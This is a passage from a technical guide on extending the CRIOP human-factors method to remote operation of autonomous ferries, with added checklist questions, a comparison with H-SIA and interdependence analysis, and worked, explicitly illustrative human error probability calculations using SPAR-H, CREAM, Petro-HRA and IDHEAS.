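The smallest change is to add performance shaping factors to the list in the right-hand column. Good candidates are the automation's transparency, the operator's trust in it, the number of machines per operator, the data link's quality, and the time since the operator last controlled a machine by hand. The researchers who tested CRIOP on milliAmpere2 also wanted factors specific to autonomous ships. A facilitator can explain five new factors in a few minutes, and the group can work through the tables as before.

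However, the group would still consider factors only at events that involve the operator, so a "transparency" factor would not have led anyone to examine the earlier decisions of the Tempe car's software. The new factors also overlap with each other and with the old ones. An operator's trust depends on how much of the machine's reasoning is visible, and the number of machines is part of workload.

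A deeper change is to ask about the four functions of the Simple Model of Cognition for the machine as well as the person. This fits the STEP diagram, which already gives the machine its own row. At each event in that row, the group asks what the sensors detect, how the software classifies it, which responses the software can choose from, and what the machine can physically do. The group then compares the machine's row with the operator's and asks what information each side needs about the other. For example, the operator may need to see how the software has classified a boat, and the software may need to detect that the operator has not looked at an alert.

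This approach is the most likely to uncover design faults before they cause trouble. It also partly addresses Hollnagel's criticism of methods that examine only the human. But it requires an engineer who knows the software, and even that engineer may be unable to explain why a neural network classified something as it did. The facilitator should also remind the group that the cognitive functions are only headings for the questions. Software that labels a boat "giving way" has applied a rule or calculated a score, which the group won't find by discussing what the ferry "thought".

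The remaining option is to treat quiet periods and handovers as events. The group adds a sticky note such as "nothing needs attention for 40 minutes" to the operator's row and asks the questions there, as it would for an alarm. It does the same wherever control passes between person and machine, between shifts, or between ferries. Johnsen and colleagues give some support for this in the 2025 edition by mentioning low workload and boredom in connection with training and other organisational barriers for remote operations. They go further in their project report, writing that designers must assess boredom and compensate for it.

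Adding a sticky note takes almost no effort, and it corrects CRIOP's bias towards busy scenarios. However, the answers can be unreliable, because operators may not admit that their attention wanders, and it is hard to imagine the fortieth minute of an uneventful watch during a lively workshop. The group should therefore compare the answers with logs, or have somebody sit in the control room on a quiet night.

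The best approach depends on how much the machine decides. If an existing control room has gained a few automatic functions, adding extra performance shaping factors may be enough. For a remote operation centre, where the machine handles most tasks, the analyst should first examine quiet periods and handovers, then ask about the machine at the two or three events where its decision matters most.

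### Fifteen added questions

The table combines all three approaches. Codes beginning with C or G show which checklist item by Johnsen and colleagues a question was adapted from. Questions marked "proposal" do not come from a published list.

| Function | Added question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A1. What has the automation detected, and where can the operator see this? | C6 |
| Observation | A2. If the automation misses or loses track of something, how will the operator notice? | C6 |
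| Observation | A3. What has the operator been doing since the last event, and for how long? | Proposal |
| Observation | A4. How old is the information on the screen, and what shows that the link has slowed or frozen? | Proposal |
| Interpretation | A5. How has the automation classified the situation, and what will it do next if nobody intervenes? | C3, C6 |
| Interpretation | A6. What has experience taught the operator about when the automation can be trusted? | Proposal |
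| Interpretation | A7. Could the operator confuse this machine with another? | G13 |
| Planning | A8. Who or what is in control now, and what exactly transfers control? | G12 |
| Planning | A9. Which responses can the automation choose from, and which useful one is missing? | Proposal |
| Planning | A10. If another machine needs help at the same time, which comes first? | G13 |
| Action | A11. Can the operator take over now, and how long will the machine take to respond? | C6.1 |
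| Action | A12. Should the operator be able to override this action? | C6.1 |
| Action | A13. If the operator does not respond or the link fails, what state will the machine end up in, and is it safe here? | C6.3 |
| Action | A14. When did the operator last do this by hand, and how well did it go? | Proposal |
| Action | A15. Could a login or other security measure delay the action? | G19.5 |

Part of A5 is based on C3, which is whether the displays support situation awareness, including awareness of what will happen next. G12 is about defining the degree of remote operation and who is responsible for what. G19.5 is whether security and safety measures interfere with each other. Johnsen and colleagues give the example of strict authentication that delays an operator in an emergency.

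The Tempe crash is the main reason for A3 and A6. A14 covers fading skill, which the existing questions about training can miss.

Nobody should ask all fifteen questions at every event, because a session is already too short for the 35 existing ones. The group can instead assign them as follows:

| When to ask | Questions |
|---|---|
| When the automation detects or decides something | A1, A2, A5, A9 |
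| During a quiet period | A3, A6 |
| When control changes hands | A8, A11, A12, A14, A15 |
| Once per scenario | A4, A7, A10, A13 |

A scenario with three automation events, one quiet period and one handover then has 23 added questions. If each takes three minutes, the session will be about 70 minutes longer. A group without that much time could drop the questions its general analysis has already answered well.

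### Four of the questions applied to the ferry

In the collision scenario, a motorboat approaches ferry A from behind while one operator supervises three ferries. Answering the original questions revealed six weak points, including that the automation does not respond to a boat behind the ferry. The answers below are illustrative, like those in the original example. They show what kind of finding each question can produce, but not how often it will.

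**A3, at the start.** An operator in the group says that on a quiet evening she writes up the previous crossing on a second screen, facing away from the cameras. She would probably take 20 seconds to notice the alert. The original time budget allowed eight seconds for this when only ferry A needed attention, with six seconds to spare. If she takes 20, she runs six seconds over the time available, even though no other ferry has called.

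The group had recommended limiting each operator to one ferry under way until a second person could take passenger calls. An operator watching one ferry will have even less to do, so the limit might make slow responses more common. The group should keep the limit, but also move the paperwork to the main screen or to the end of the shift.

When the automation detects the boat, A5 adds little to the diagnosis because the original questions had already exposed the misleading "giving way" label and the automation's lack of response. Its benefit is that the group now discusses what the software should do.

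The ferry needs 14 seconds to move clear, so the automation could in principle wait until the boat was 126 metres away before turning. An operator has to start responding much earlier, because noticing, understanding and deciding take most of the time. An automatic turn may therefore be a better barrier than a faster alert, provided the ferry's sensors can confirm that no other vessel is alongside.

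**A8, when the operator takes over.** The operator starts to take control at 62 seconds, and the request reaches the ferry at 64 seconds. According to the engineer, the automation then immediately stops avoiding obstacles ahead. The operator's first steering order arrives at 70 seconds. For those six seconds nobody is steering the ferry, which travels 18 metres while the operator is looking at the rear camera.

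None of the original questions revealed this gap, because they were about the operator's task, which the operator was doing correctly. To close it, the automation should keep avoiding obstacles until the first order arrives, and the panel should show clearly whether the operator or the automation is steering.

**A13** applies once to the whole scenario. The engineer says that the ferry stops and holds its position if it loses the link. Suppose the link fails at 40 seconds, when the boat is 450 metres away. The boat will reach the ferry in 50 seconds if the ferry keeps moving, but in about 38 seconds if it stops at once.

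The original group had warned that an operator might make the mistake of stopping, and it now finds that the designers have programmed the same mistake into the ferry. The answer also conflicts with CRIOP's outline for a lost connection, in which the ferry completes its crossing alone. The builder needs to decide when the ferry should stop, continue or turn aside, and test each response with traffic on every side.

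### Modelling the person and the machine together

Even with added questions, the group is still using a table designed for one operator, whereas two other methods start with the person and the machine as a pair.

Marilia Ramos, Christoph Thieme, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh developed the Human-System Interaction in Autonomy method, or H-SIA. Thieme also co-wrote the 2025 edition of CRIOP. The analyst first draws an event sequence diagram, which begins with an event such as a boat approaching from behind and branches according to whether each later event succeeds or fails. The analyst then breaks the events down into tasks for each actor. This concurrent task analysis shows which tasks happen at the same time and which depend on the results of others.

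For the ferry, the event "operator takes control" would include tasks for the operator, such as selecting the right ferry and requesting control, and tasks for the ferry, such as sending the camera picture and releasing the steering. The analyst would see that the ferry releases the steering before the operator has sent an order. Question A8 revealed the same gap, but only because someone thought to ask it there. In H-SIA, drawing the tasks side by side makes the gap hard to overlook. The diagrams are also a better starting point for calculating probabilities than a list of weak points.

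Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed interdependence analysis in their research on teams of people and robots. The designer lists the tasks and the abilities each requires, then rates how well every team member could perform or support them. The designer uses the ratings to identify where one member depends on another, and then works out what each member must be able to observe, predict and influence.

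One row for the ferry would be "judge whether the boat will turn". The automation cannot do this reliably, but the operator can with the camera picture and the boat's closing speed, so the display must show both. Another row would be "turn the ferry in time". The automation is fast enough to do this and the operator may not be, which is a reason to let the automation turn the ferry and give the operator a way to stop it.

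| | Adapted CRIOP questions | Interdependence analysis | H-SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An imagined incident | A list of tasks | A sequence of events that can succeed or fail |
| Main result | Weak points and recommendations | Requirements for sharing information and control | Linked diagrams of events and tasks |
| Strength | Draws on operators' experience | Compares ways of dividing the work | Traces how one actor's failure affects another |
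| Main weakness | Depends on asking the right question at the right event | Can miss conditions such as boredom | Needs a trained analyst and a fairly complete design |
| Rough extra time for one scenario | About an hour | Half a day | Several days |

The times in the last row are estimates, not published figures. An interdependence analysis for a table of 12 tasks, at ten minutes each, would take a two-hour session plus preparation. H-SIA takes longer because the analyst has to draw the diagrams from design documents, check them with engineers and operators, and revise them whenever the design changes.

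The methods work well in sequence. Interdependence analysis is most useful early, when the project can still change which tasks the machine does. An adapted CRIOP workshop can follow once there is a design for operators to react to. H-SIA is worth the effort for the one or two scenarios that could kill people and depend on close timing between operator and machine, such as the ferry collision, but probably not for a routine docking.

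### Trying out an adapted table

The 2025 additions were tested informally. According to the project report, Johnsen and colleagues discussed new questions at an industry meeting in October 2023 and sent them to companies in August 2024. They then reviewed the questions with Equinor in two one-day meetings, which produced no major comments. They distributed the method at the end of April 2025 and had received no general criticism by late July. Some users reported good results in drilling, and others commented on screens and alarms. Three months is a short time, though, and the lack of general criticism may mean only that few people had used the method.

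SINTEF's account of the Neptun Deep platform contains better evidence than participants' general approval, because an assessor can trace a finding to particular questions. New questions about screens led the group to discuss whether equipment from different suppliers had standardised interfaces. It did not, and the project followed this up.

An assessor can first test a new table on a past accident. A group works through the questions using the design of the system as it was before the accident, without the outcome or any recognisable names. A less famous accident than Tempe is better, because hindsight would influence the answers of anyone who recognised the case.

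The next step is to compare the adapted table with the original. Two groups with different operators analyse the same two scenarios. The first group uses the original table for one scenario and the adapted table for the other, and the second group does the reverse. The groups spend the same amount of time on each table, because the longer table may otherwise reveal more weak points just by prolonging the discussion. The assessor counts the weak points that operators and engineers accept as real, including those that only one table revealed. With just two groups, a difference of one or two findings could easily be due to chance.

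During these sessions, the scribe records how long each question takes and what it produces. After about three scenarios, the assessor can use the record to revise the table.

| What the record shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The question revealed something no other question did | Keep it |
| It produced the same finding as another question | Merge the two |
| Nobody could answer it | Find somebody who can before deciding |
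| People answered, but nothing followed | Move it to a reserve list |
| It took a long time and produced only general complaints | Reword it for a specific event |

A question about a rare but deadly failure may be worth keeping even if it produces no findings in three scenarios. A13 is an example, since links seldom fail during a near collision. The assessor should therefore review each deletion with an operator and an engineer rather than rely on the count alone.

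Trials also tend to lengthen a table, because people easily think of new questions but few want to be responsible for removing one. The general checklists, the 72 scenario questions in the 2025 edition, Kirwan's 50 points and the 15 added questions total 373 items. A group that tries to answer them all will start answering "yes" to save time and will spend no longer on important questions than on trivial ones. One safeguard is to set a maximum number of questions for each scenario and remove one whenever somebody adds another.

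SINTEF tested a much shorter list on a control room for a fleet of autonomous trailers. A language model selected about 20 CRIOP questions and suggested about five "edge cases", unusual situations that would be hard to manage from the control room. The team added some questions of its own, spent less time than usual, and received positive feedback from the project. SINTEF does not report comparing this list with one chosen by experts, so it is unclear what the model left out.

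People can also leave out too much. Johnsen and colleagues note in the project report that some users remove questions identified as important. A team under pressure may be tempted to drop a question whose answer could raise costs, such as how many ferries one operator can supervise. Whoever removes a question should write down the reason and sign it, so the next group knows the omission was deliberate and can decide whether the reason still holds.

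## How to turn the answers into error probabilities

Most projects can act on the weak points a CRIOP study finds without knowing how often each failure would occur. But some clients and regulators want an error probability, and several methods of human reliability analysis can produce one from much the same information. Their results for the same ferry operator on the same busy night can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so an assessor needs to know how the probabilities were derived before passing them on.

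### When a number is needed

Error probabilities are usually needed for a quantitative risk analysis, the offshore counterpart of the probabilistic risk assessments used in nuclear power. Analysts combine the frequency of events such as leaks and collisions with the probability that each barrier fails. An operator who has to close a valve or turn a ferry is one of those barriers, so analysts also need the probability that the operator fails.

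Identifying weak points is enough, without estimating error probabilities, when the remedy is cheap or when the decision would be the same at any plausible probability. In the ferry scenario, giving collision alerts their own sound costs little, so nobody needs an error probability to justify it. The number of ferries per operator is a harder decision because the centre's savings depend on it, and management will want to know how much risk a third ferry adds.

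### Defining the failure

An error probability applies to one defined event with a time limit, such as "The operator does not order a turn early enough for ferry A to clear the motorboat's path." Anyone watching a simulator run could tell whether that had happened, whereas "The operator handles the alert badly" is too vague to judge.

A failure is better defined by its outcome than by a departure from procedure. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) describes how operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant departed from an emergency procedure because they expected another remedy to work. It did work, and the company later changed the procedure to match their actions. An analyst who counted every departure as a failure would have counted this one too.

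An analyst who relies only on CRIOP answers as inputs will rate the situation too harshly. The CRIOP group was looking for problems, so its notes contain little about conditions that help the operator.

### SPAR-H: a base value and eight multipliers

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simplified method for American nuclear plants, described in a 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883. The analyst starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action, then multiplies it by a number for each of eight performance shaping factors. Diagnosis roughly covers the first three functions of the Simple Model of Cognition (observation, interpretation and planning), and action covers the fourth.

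The table lists the multipliers for diagnosis, from worst to best. The choice of CRIOP questions is a suggestion.

| SPAR-H factor | CRIOP questions that help to rate it | Multipliers for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 9, 61 | Certain failure, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| Stress | 62, 64 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Complexity | 20–22, 58 | 5, 2, 1, 0.1 |
| Experience and training | 37–41 | 10, 1, 0.5 |
| Procedures | 42–45 | 50, 20, 5, 1, 0.5 |
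| Interface | 46–49 | 50, 10, 1, 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | 59, 60, 73 | Certain failure, 5, 1 |
| Work processes | 50–56 | 2, 1, 0.8 |

The case is the busy shift from the ferry scenario. A motorboat is approaching ferry A from behind while the operator helps a passenger on ferry B. Of the 60 seconds between detection and impact, 27 go on the alert, the controls, the data link and the ferry's own movement. That leaves 33 seconds to notice, understand and decide, and the group estimated that the operator needs 47. **These times and all the ratings below are illustrative.**

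In SPAR-H, time is "barely adequate" when the operator has about two thirds of the average time required. Here the operator has 70%, so the multiplier is 10. The interface is "poor" because the alert looks routine and the label is wrong, which gives a second multiplier of 10. Handling two ferries makes the task moderately complex, for a multiplier of 2. The other five factors stay at 1.

0.01 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2.0

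A probability cannot exceed 1, so SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more negative factors:

Error probability = (base × product) ÷ (base × (product − 1) + 1)

With a product of 200, the formula gives 2.0 ÷ 2.99 = 0.67. It in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99, or 200 failures in 299 attempts.

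If the operator also has to carry out the action, the analyst adds the probability of an error in doing so. The base probability for an action is 0.001, and multiplying it by 10 for the poor interface gives 0.01. This brings the total error probability to 0.68, nearly all of it from the diagnosis.

Because the correction applies only when there are three or more negative factors, rating a task as less complex can raise its calculated error probability. If the group decides that this task is not complex, two negative factors remain and the correction no longer applies. The result is then 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, or certain failure, compared with 0.67 before. An analyst can avoid this by using the correction whatever the number of negative factors, which gives 0.50 here, but should then report the change to the method.

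Other defensible ratings change the result less than one might expect. Giving credit for experienced operators (a multiplier of 0.5) lowers it to 0.50, and treating the missing rule on which ferry comes first as an incomplete procedure (a multiplier of 20) raises it to 0.98. Once several factors are bad, the method mainly shows that the operator will probably fail.

It is harder to explain why a poor interface should multiply errors by 10 rather than 5 or 30. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* was written to document where the numbers came from, because the manual doesn't explain this clearly. Most come from THERP. The multipliers also treat the factors as separate influences. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) addresses this problem for SPAR-H's eight factors. In the ferry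 case, the poor interface is partly why time is short, so the product of 200 probably counts some of the difficulty twice.

### CREAM: the same operator, lower numbers

CREAM, which Hollnagel now calls obsolete, remains in wide use, and its conditions closely match CRIOP's factors. In the basic version, the analyst counts how many of the nine conditions reduce reliability and how many improve it, then reads a control mode from a diagram. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* reproduces Hollnagel's ranges:

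| Control mode | Range of error probabilities |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.00005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1.0 |

In the extended version, the analyst chooses the most likely type of failure for each step, looks up its nominal probability, and multiplies it by a weight for each condition. The weights depend on which function fails. The next table applies both versions to the busy shift, using weights from Hollnagel's 1998 book. The example assumes a comfortable control room at night, staffed by former ship's officers who work well together.

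| Condition | Rating | Effect in the basic version | Weight for observation | Weight for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Efficient | None | 1 | 1 |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Improves | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interface | Inappropriate | Reduces | 5 | 1 |
| Procedures | Inappropriate | Reduces | 2 | 1 |
| Simultaneous goals | More than capacity | Reduces | 2 | 2 |
| Available time | Continuously inadequate | Reduces | 5 | 5 |
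| Time of day | Night | Reduces | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training and expertise | Adequate, high experience | Improves | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Improves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **5 reduce, 3 improve** | **38.4** | **2.4** |

*Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same count in its example. Five conditions that reduce reliability and three that improve it put the operator in the opportunistic mode, so the error probability is between 0.01 and 0.5. SPAR-H's 0.67 is above that range.

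In the extended version, the error probability depends on which failure the analyst considers most likely. If the operator never notices the alert, the failure type is "observation not made", which has a nominal value of 0.007, and the error probability is 0.007 × 38.4 = 0.27. If the operator notices the alert but understands it too late, the type is "delayed interpretation", and the probability is 0.01 × 2.4 = 0.024. The second probability is much lower partly because Hollnagel's weights give the interface no effect on interpretation. This can be badly wrong, for example when a display labels a speeding boat "giving way".

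The results also depend on the rating for time. CREAM's middle level, "temporarily inadequate", has no effect on reliability. A shortage of less than a minute could reasonably count as temporary, and changing only this rating would cut the two results to 0.054 and 0.005. The lower result is less than a hundredth of the SPAR-H figure.

The nominal values also need checking, because papers reproduce them differently. The NDT study lists 0.003 for a missed action. *Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach*, which applies a simplified form of CREAM to aircraft approaches, gives 0.0005 in its text for the same failure type but calculates with 0.03, which is 60 times higher. A tenfold error in the observation value would turn the ferry's 0.27 into 2.7, and extended CREAM has no correction like SPAR-H's to flag or limit the result.

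The basic version also has gaps. *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN*, a study of a petrochemical control room, found 52 combinations of conditions on Hollnagel's diagram and 28 that needed further interpretation. Some analysts avoid both the gaps and the wide ranges by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Wu and colleagues used one for 13 jobs in a steelworks. For the first job, transporting molten iron, the network gave a 90.5% chance of the tactical mode and an 8.9% chance of the strategic mode, which they converted into an error probability of 0.0043. The single figure is easier to enter into a risk analysis than a range, but it is based on scores from four experts rather than counts of errors.

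In his introduction to CREAM, Hollnagel asks users to supplement the method with information about the specific application, including values for performance parameters. The NDT study gives an idea of the work this takes. To analyse how inspectors read radiographs, the researchers spent two weeks observing at two plants, held 20 interviews and five focus groups, and divided the job into 31 subtasks. A one-day CRIOP workshop provides some of the same information, but it can't replace observing people at work.

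### Petro-HRA: SPAR-H for offshore work

Norwegian researchers started the Petro-HRA project in 2012 because SPAR-H was made for nuclear plants. They kept SPAR-H's basic calculation but changed much of the rest. Petro-HRA uses a single base error probability of 0.01 for all tasks, since offshore operators rarely act without some diagnosis. It has nine performance shaping factors, with definitions and levels for the petroleum industry.

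The interface factor shows why the changes were necessary. During development, the researchers recommended against adopting SPAR-H's version unchanged because it did not suit computerised control rooms. They wanted more levels, including one for an interface so bad that nobody could reasonably expect the operator to succeed. That level applies while the boat is in the blind spot behind the ferry, because the sensors cannot detect it there and so the display cannot show it.

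IFE's *The Petro-HRA Guideline* presents the method as mainly for use within a quantitative risk analysis, although it can also stand alone. The method first appeared in 2017. IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project* describes a revision that Equinor funded in 2020, for which IFE and DNV reviewed ten technical reports and interviewed users. The revision made the text clearer and added new examples, which suggests that users had found the method hard to apply consistently.

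Petro-HRA covers what people do after an initiating event, such as a leak. In CRIOP's pump scenario, it covers the night operator's failure to notice the leaking oil, but not the earlier order to switch to pump B, because that order causes the leak. An analyst who applied Petro-HRA to the whole scenario without checking its scope would either leave out the first error or use the method for something it was not designed to handle. A fault tree is a more natural way to model that error.

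### IDHEAS: time as a separate question

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its Integrated Human Event Analysis System, IDHEAS, partly in response to an international test of older methods and to the Fukushima accident. The version for practical use is in Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. It has five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The first four correspond closely to Hollnagel's, so an analyst can start from a CRIOP group's notes under observation, interpretation, planning and action. *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* applies the method to digital control rooms and explains that human reliability analysis had come to be used in situations that earlier methods did not cover.

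IDHEAS-ECA's treatment of time is especially useful for remote supervision. SPAR-H reduces time to one multiplier, whereas in IDHEAS-ECA the analyst separately estimates the chance that the response takes longer than the time available and the chance that the operator fails at one of the functions even with enough time.

The first part is easy to work out for the ferry if somebody has measured response times. Suppose simulator runs showed that total response times are normally distributed around the averages in the time budget, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. The table compares the chance of responding too late with the SPAR-H result for diagnosis.

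| Situation | Average response | Time until impact | Chance of being late | SPAR-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ferry A needs attention | 54 s | 60 s | 34% | 0.10 |
| Ferry B needs attention too | 74 s | 60 s | 82% | 0.67 |
| Ferry B too, with a better alert and an automatic camera view | 59 s | 60 s | 47% | 0.02 |

The last row shows that SPAR-H can greatly overstate the benefit of a remedy. Improving the alert and camera removes the multiplier for the interface. It also removes the multiplier for time, because the operator now has just enough time on average. The error probability therefore drops from 0.67 to 0.02. But the average response leaves only one second to spare, so nearly half of all responses would still be late.

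The time calculation has its own weaknesses. Dougherty pointed out that it does little to explain why people are slow, and that starting the clock at the alarm is wrong when operators have been expecting it. A remote operator may instead still be thinking about another ferry when the alarm sounds. He also warned that with plenty of time the curves produce absurdly small probabilities, which led some analysts to set a floor such as 0.00001. On a ferry crossing with twenty minutes to spare, the operator is far more likely to misunderstand the problem than to run out of time.

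### How well the numbers hold up

The best evidence comes from two studies that compared predictions with the performance of real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed nuclear crews worked through accident scenarios in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts using different methods predicted the results without seeing them. One accident was a leak inside a steam generator. One of the 14 crews took too long to isolate the damaged generator in a straightforward version, and seven did in a version with misleading indications. No method was consistently the best, and estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more.

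That study could not fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it, so a follow-up at an American plant's simulator gave each method to at least two teams. Even teams using the same method reached different numbers, largely because they had understood the crew's task differently. This is a good reason to run a CRIOP scenario analysis first, since the quality of the task description seems to matter at least as much as the choice of multipliers.

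Simulator studies can test only fairly high error probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the true error probability could still be as high as 0.19 at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Lew, Mortenson and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Development of a Dynamic Cognitive Modeling Architecture of Human Reliability Simulation* that licensed operators are too scarce and expensive for laboratory studies to yield statistically useful error rates. Analysts therefore rely mainly on expert judgement.

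Lew and colleagues want to replace some of that judgement with simulated operators, whose performance would change as time pressure or fatigue increased. Their simplified plant simulator runs 100 times as fast as a full one, but even a small test with five alarms, five possible responses and five distracting alarms needed about a million training repetitions for each action. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) mentions a related approach that links SPAR-H to a simulation of how the factors change over time. Both approaches suit supervisory control, where an operator can go from idle to overloaded in seconds, but both still need data on how real people respond.

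*Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) offers a framework for incorporating human performance data into estimates of error probability. The framework will help with remote supervision only when someone has collected data on remote supervisors.

The ferry example is easier to test than most nuclear tasks because some of its estimated error probabilities are so high. In 20 simulator runs, about 13 should fail if the error probability is 0.67, and most likely none will if it is 0.024. Twenty runs with several operators would therefore show which figure is closer, with much less effort than arguing about multipliers.

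### Numbers for autonomous ships

Researchers have made more progress in describing the errors remote ship operators could make than in measuring how often they make them. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, whose group later developed H-SIA, analysed collision avoidance by operators ashore. They broke the work into tasks and identified the human failures that could lead to a collision. This provides the structure needed for a calculation, but they did not assign probabilities to the failures.

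In 2020, Mingyang Zhang and colleagues combined THERP with a Bayesian network to model the probability of errors in a shore control centre for autonomous cargo ships. No such centre had a long operating record, so the inputs to such a model have to come from THERP's nuclear tables, conventional shipping or experts. The model is useful for seeing which errors contribute most to the total if the inputs are roughly right, but its absolute figures are much weaker evidence.

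*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) shows how much the field still borrows from other settings. Its survey of human factors methods includes Petro-HRA, from the offshore industry, and SLIM, a method based on expert ratings that analysts have used to assess the transfer of pilots to ships. That task, which involves climbing a ladder from a pilot boat, has little in common with watching three ferries on a screen.

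The nuclear industry also lacks data on its own automated plants. Analyses of microreactors, which are small and much more automated than conventional plants, have largely used broad categories, generic databases or simplified base values. Ferry operators therefore cannot expect to find suitable numbers in nuclear handbooks.

### Why nuclear multipliers may not carry over

SPAR-H's base values assume a nuclear control room in which a trained crew has alarms, detailed procedures and usually several minutes or more. Dougherty mentions a median response time of about four minutes in one of Swain's curves. The ferry operator is alone and has about half a minute. A multiplier of 10 for "barely adequate" time may be reasonable when the operator is a few minutes short on a half-hour task, but it may be quite wrong when the whole task must be done in about half a minute.

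None of SPAR-H's eight factors covers how long the operator has watched without anything happening, how much they trust the automation, or how many machines they supervise. An analyst can put these under fitness for duty, experience or complexity, but nobody derived the multipliers for those factors from such conditions. The Tempe operator was trained, rested and under no unusual stress. An analyst assessing the car a week before the crash could have rated most of the factors other than available time as nominal.

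It is also unclear what counts as one opportunity for error. A base value of 0.01 means one failure in 100 attempts at a task. Closing a valve is one attempt, but watching a road for 19 minutes could be one attempt or a thousand. For continuous supervision, it makes more sense to measure the share of time the operator is ready to respond, which analysts can do directly from recordings of real shifts. In Tempe, the share of driving time the operator spent looking down towards her phone is a better guide to the chance of a missed hazard than any multiplier for complacency would be.

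The most dangerous mistake is to multiply the machine's failure probability by the operator's as if they were independent. Suppose the software misjudges one boat in 1,000 and the operator misses one in ten. Multiplying gives one unprotected encounter in 10,000. But if the software fails mostly in fog, when the operator can hardly see either, the operator may miss two in three of the boats the software misjudges. The risk is then nearly seven times as high.

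Repeated human checks can all fail in the same way. The NDT study began with a weld in a French nuclear plant that inspectors had radiographed three times. Five qualified people made six readings of the images, and none recorded the 70-millimetre flaw that a later rereading found. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of missing the flaw, the chance of all six missing it would be one in a million. More probably, the readers shared the same expectations and lacked the same information, since none of the inspection companies had requested the original manufacturing radiographs. Similarly, if a second operator in a remote operation centre looks at the same misleading label as the first, the second check may add much less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

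### Reporting a range

A single figure such as 0.67 looks like a measurement, and later readers will treat it as one. The following rule is a proposal for remote supervision, not part of any of these methods:

1. State the event, the time limit and the conditions next to the number.
2. Calculate it with at least two methods, and repeat each calculation with any other rating that a member of the group seriously defended.
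3. Report the lowest and highest results, rounded to one significant figure, and name the assumption that makes the most difference.
4. Unless there are data from the task itself, never report a range narrower than a factor of ten.
5. Discard a result that contradicts better evidence, and explain why.

For the busy ferry shift, the estimated error probabilities range from 0.005 to 1 after rounding. They depend most on which type of failure the CREAM analyst considers most likely, a choice that changes the result about elevenfold. If simulator runs confirmed the averages in the time budget, more than half of the responses would be late, and the analyst could discard all the CREAM results. Until then, there is no good basis for reporting a narrower range.

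The range from 0.005 to 1 may still be enough for a decision. Suppose a motorboat approaches like this ten times a year while another ferry needs help, and its driver never looks up. An error probability of 0.005 would mean a collision about every 20 years, and a probability of 1 would mean ten a year. An owner who accepts no more than one collision in 100 years has to add a barrier even at 0.005, so they don't need a better estimate. An owner who would accept one in ten years cannot decide from these figures, and should pay for the 20 simulator runs before adding another ferry.
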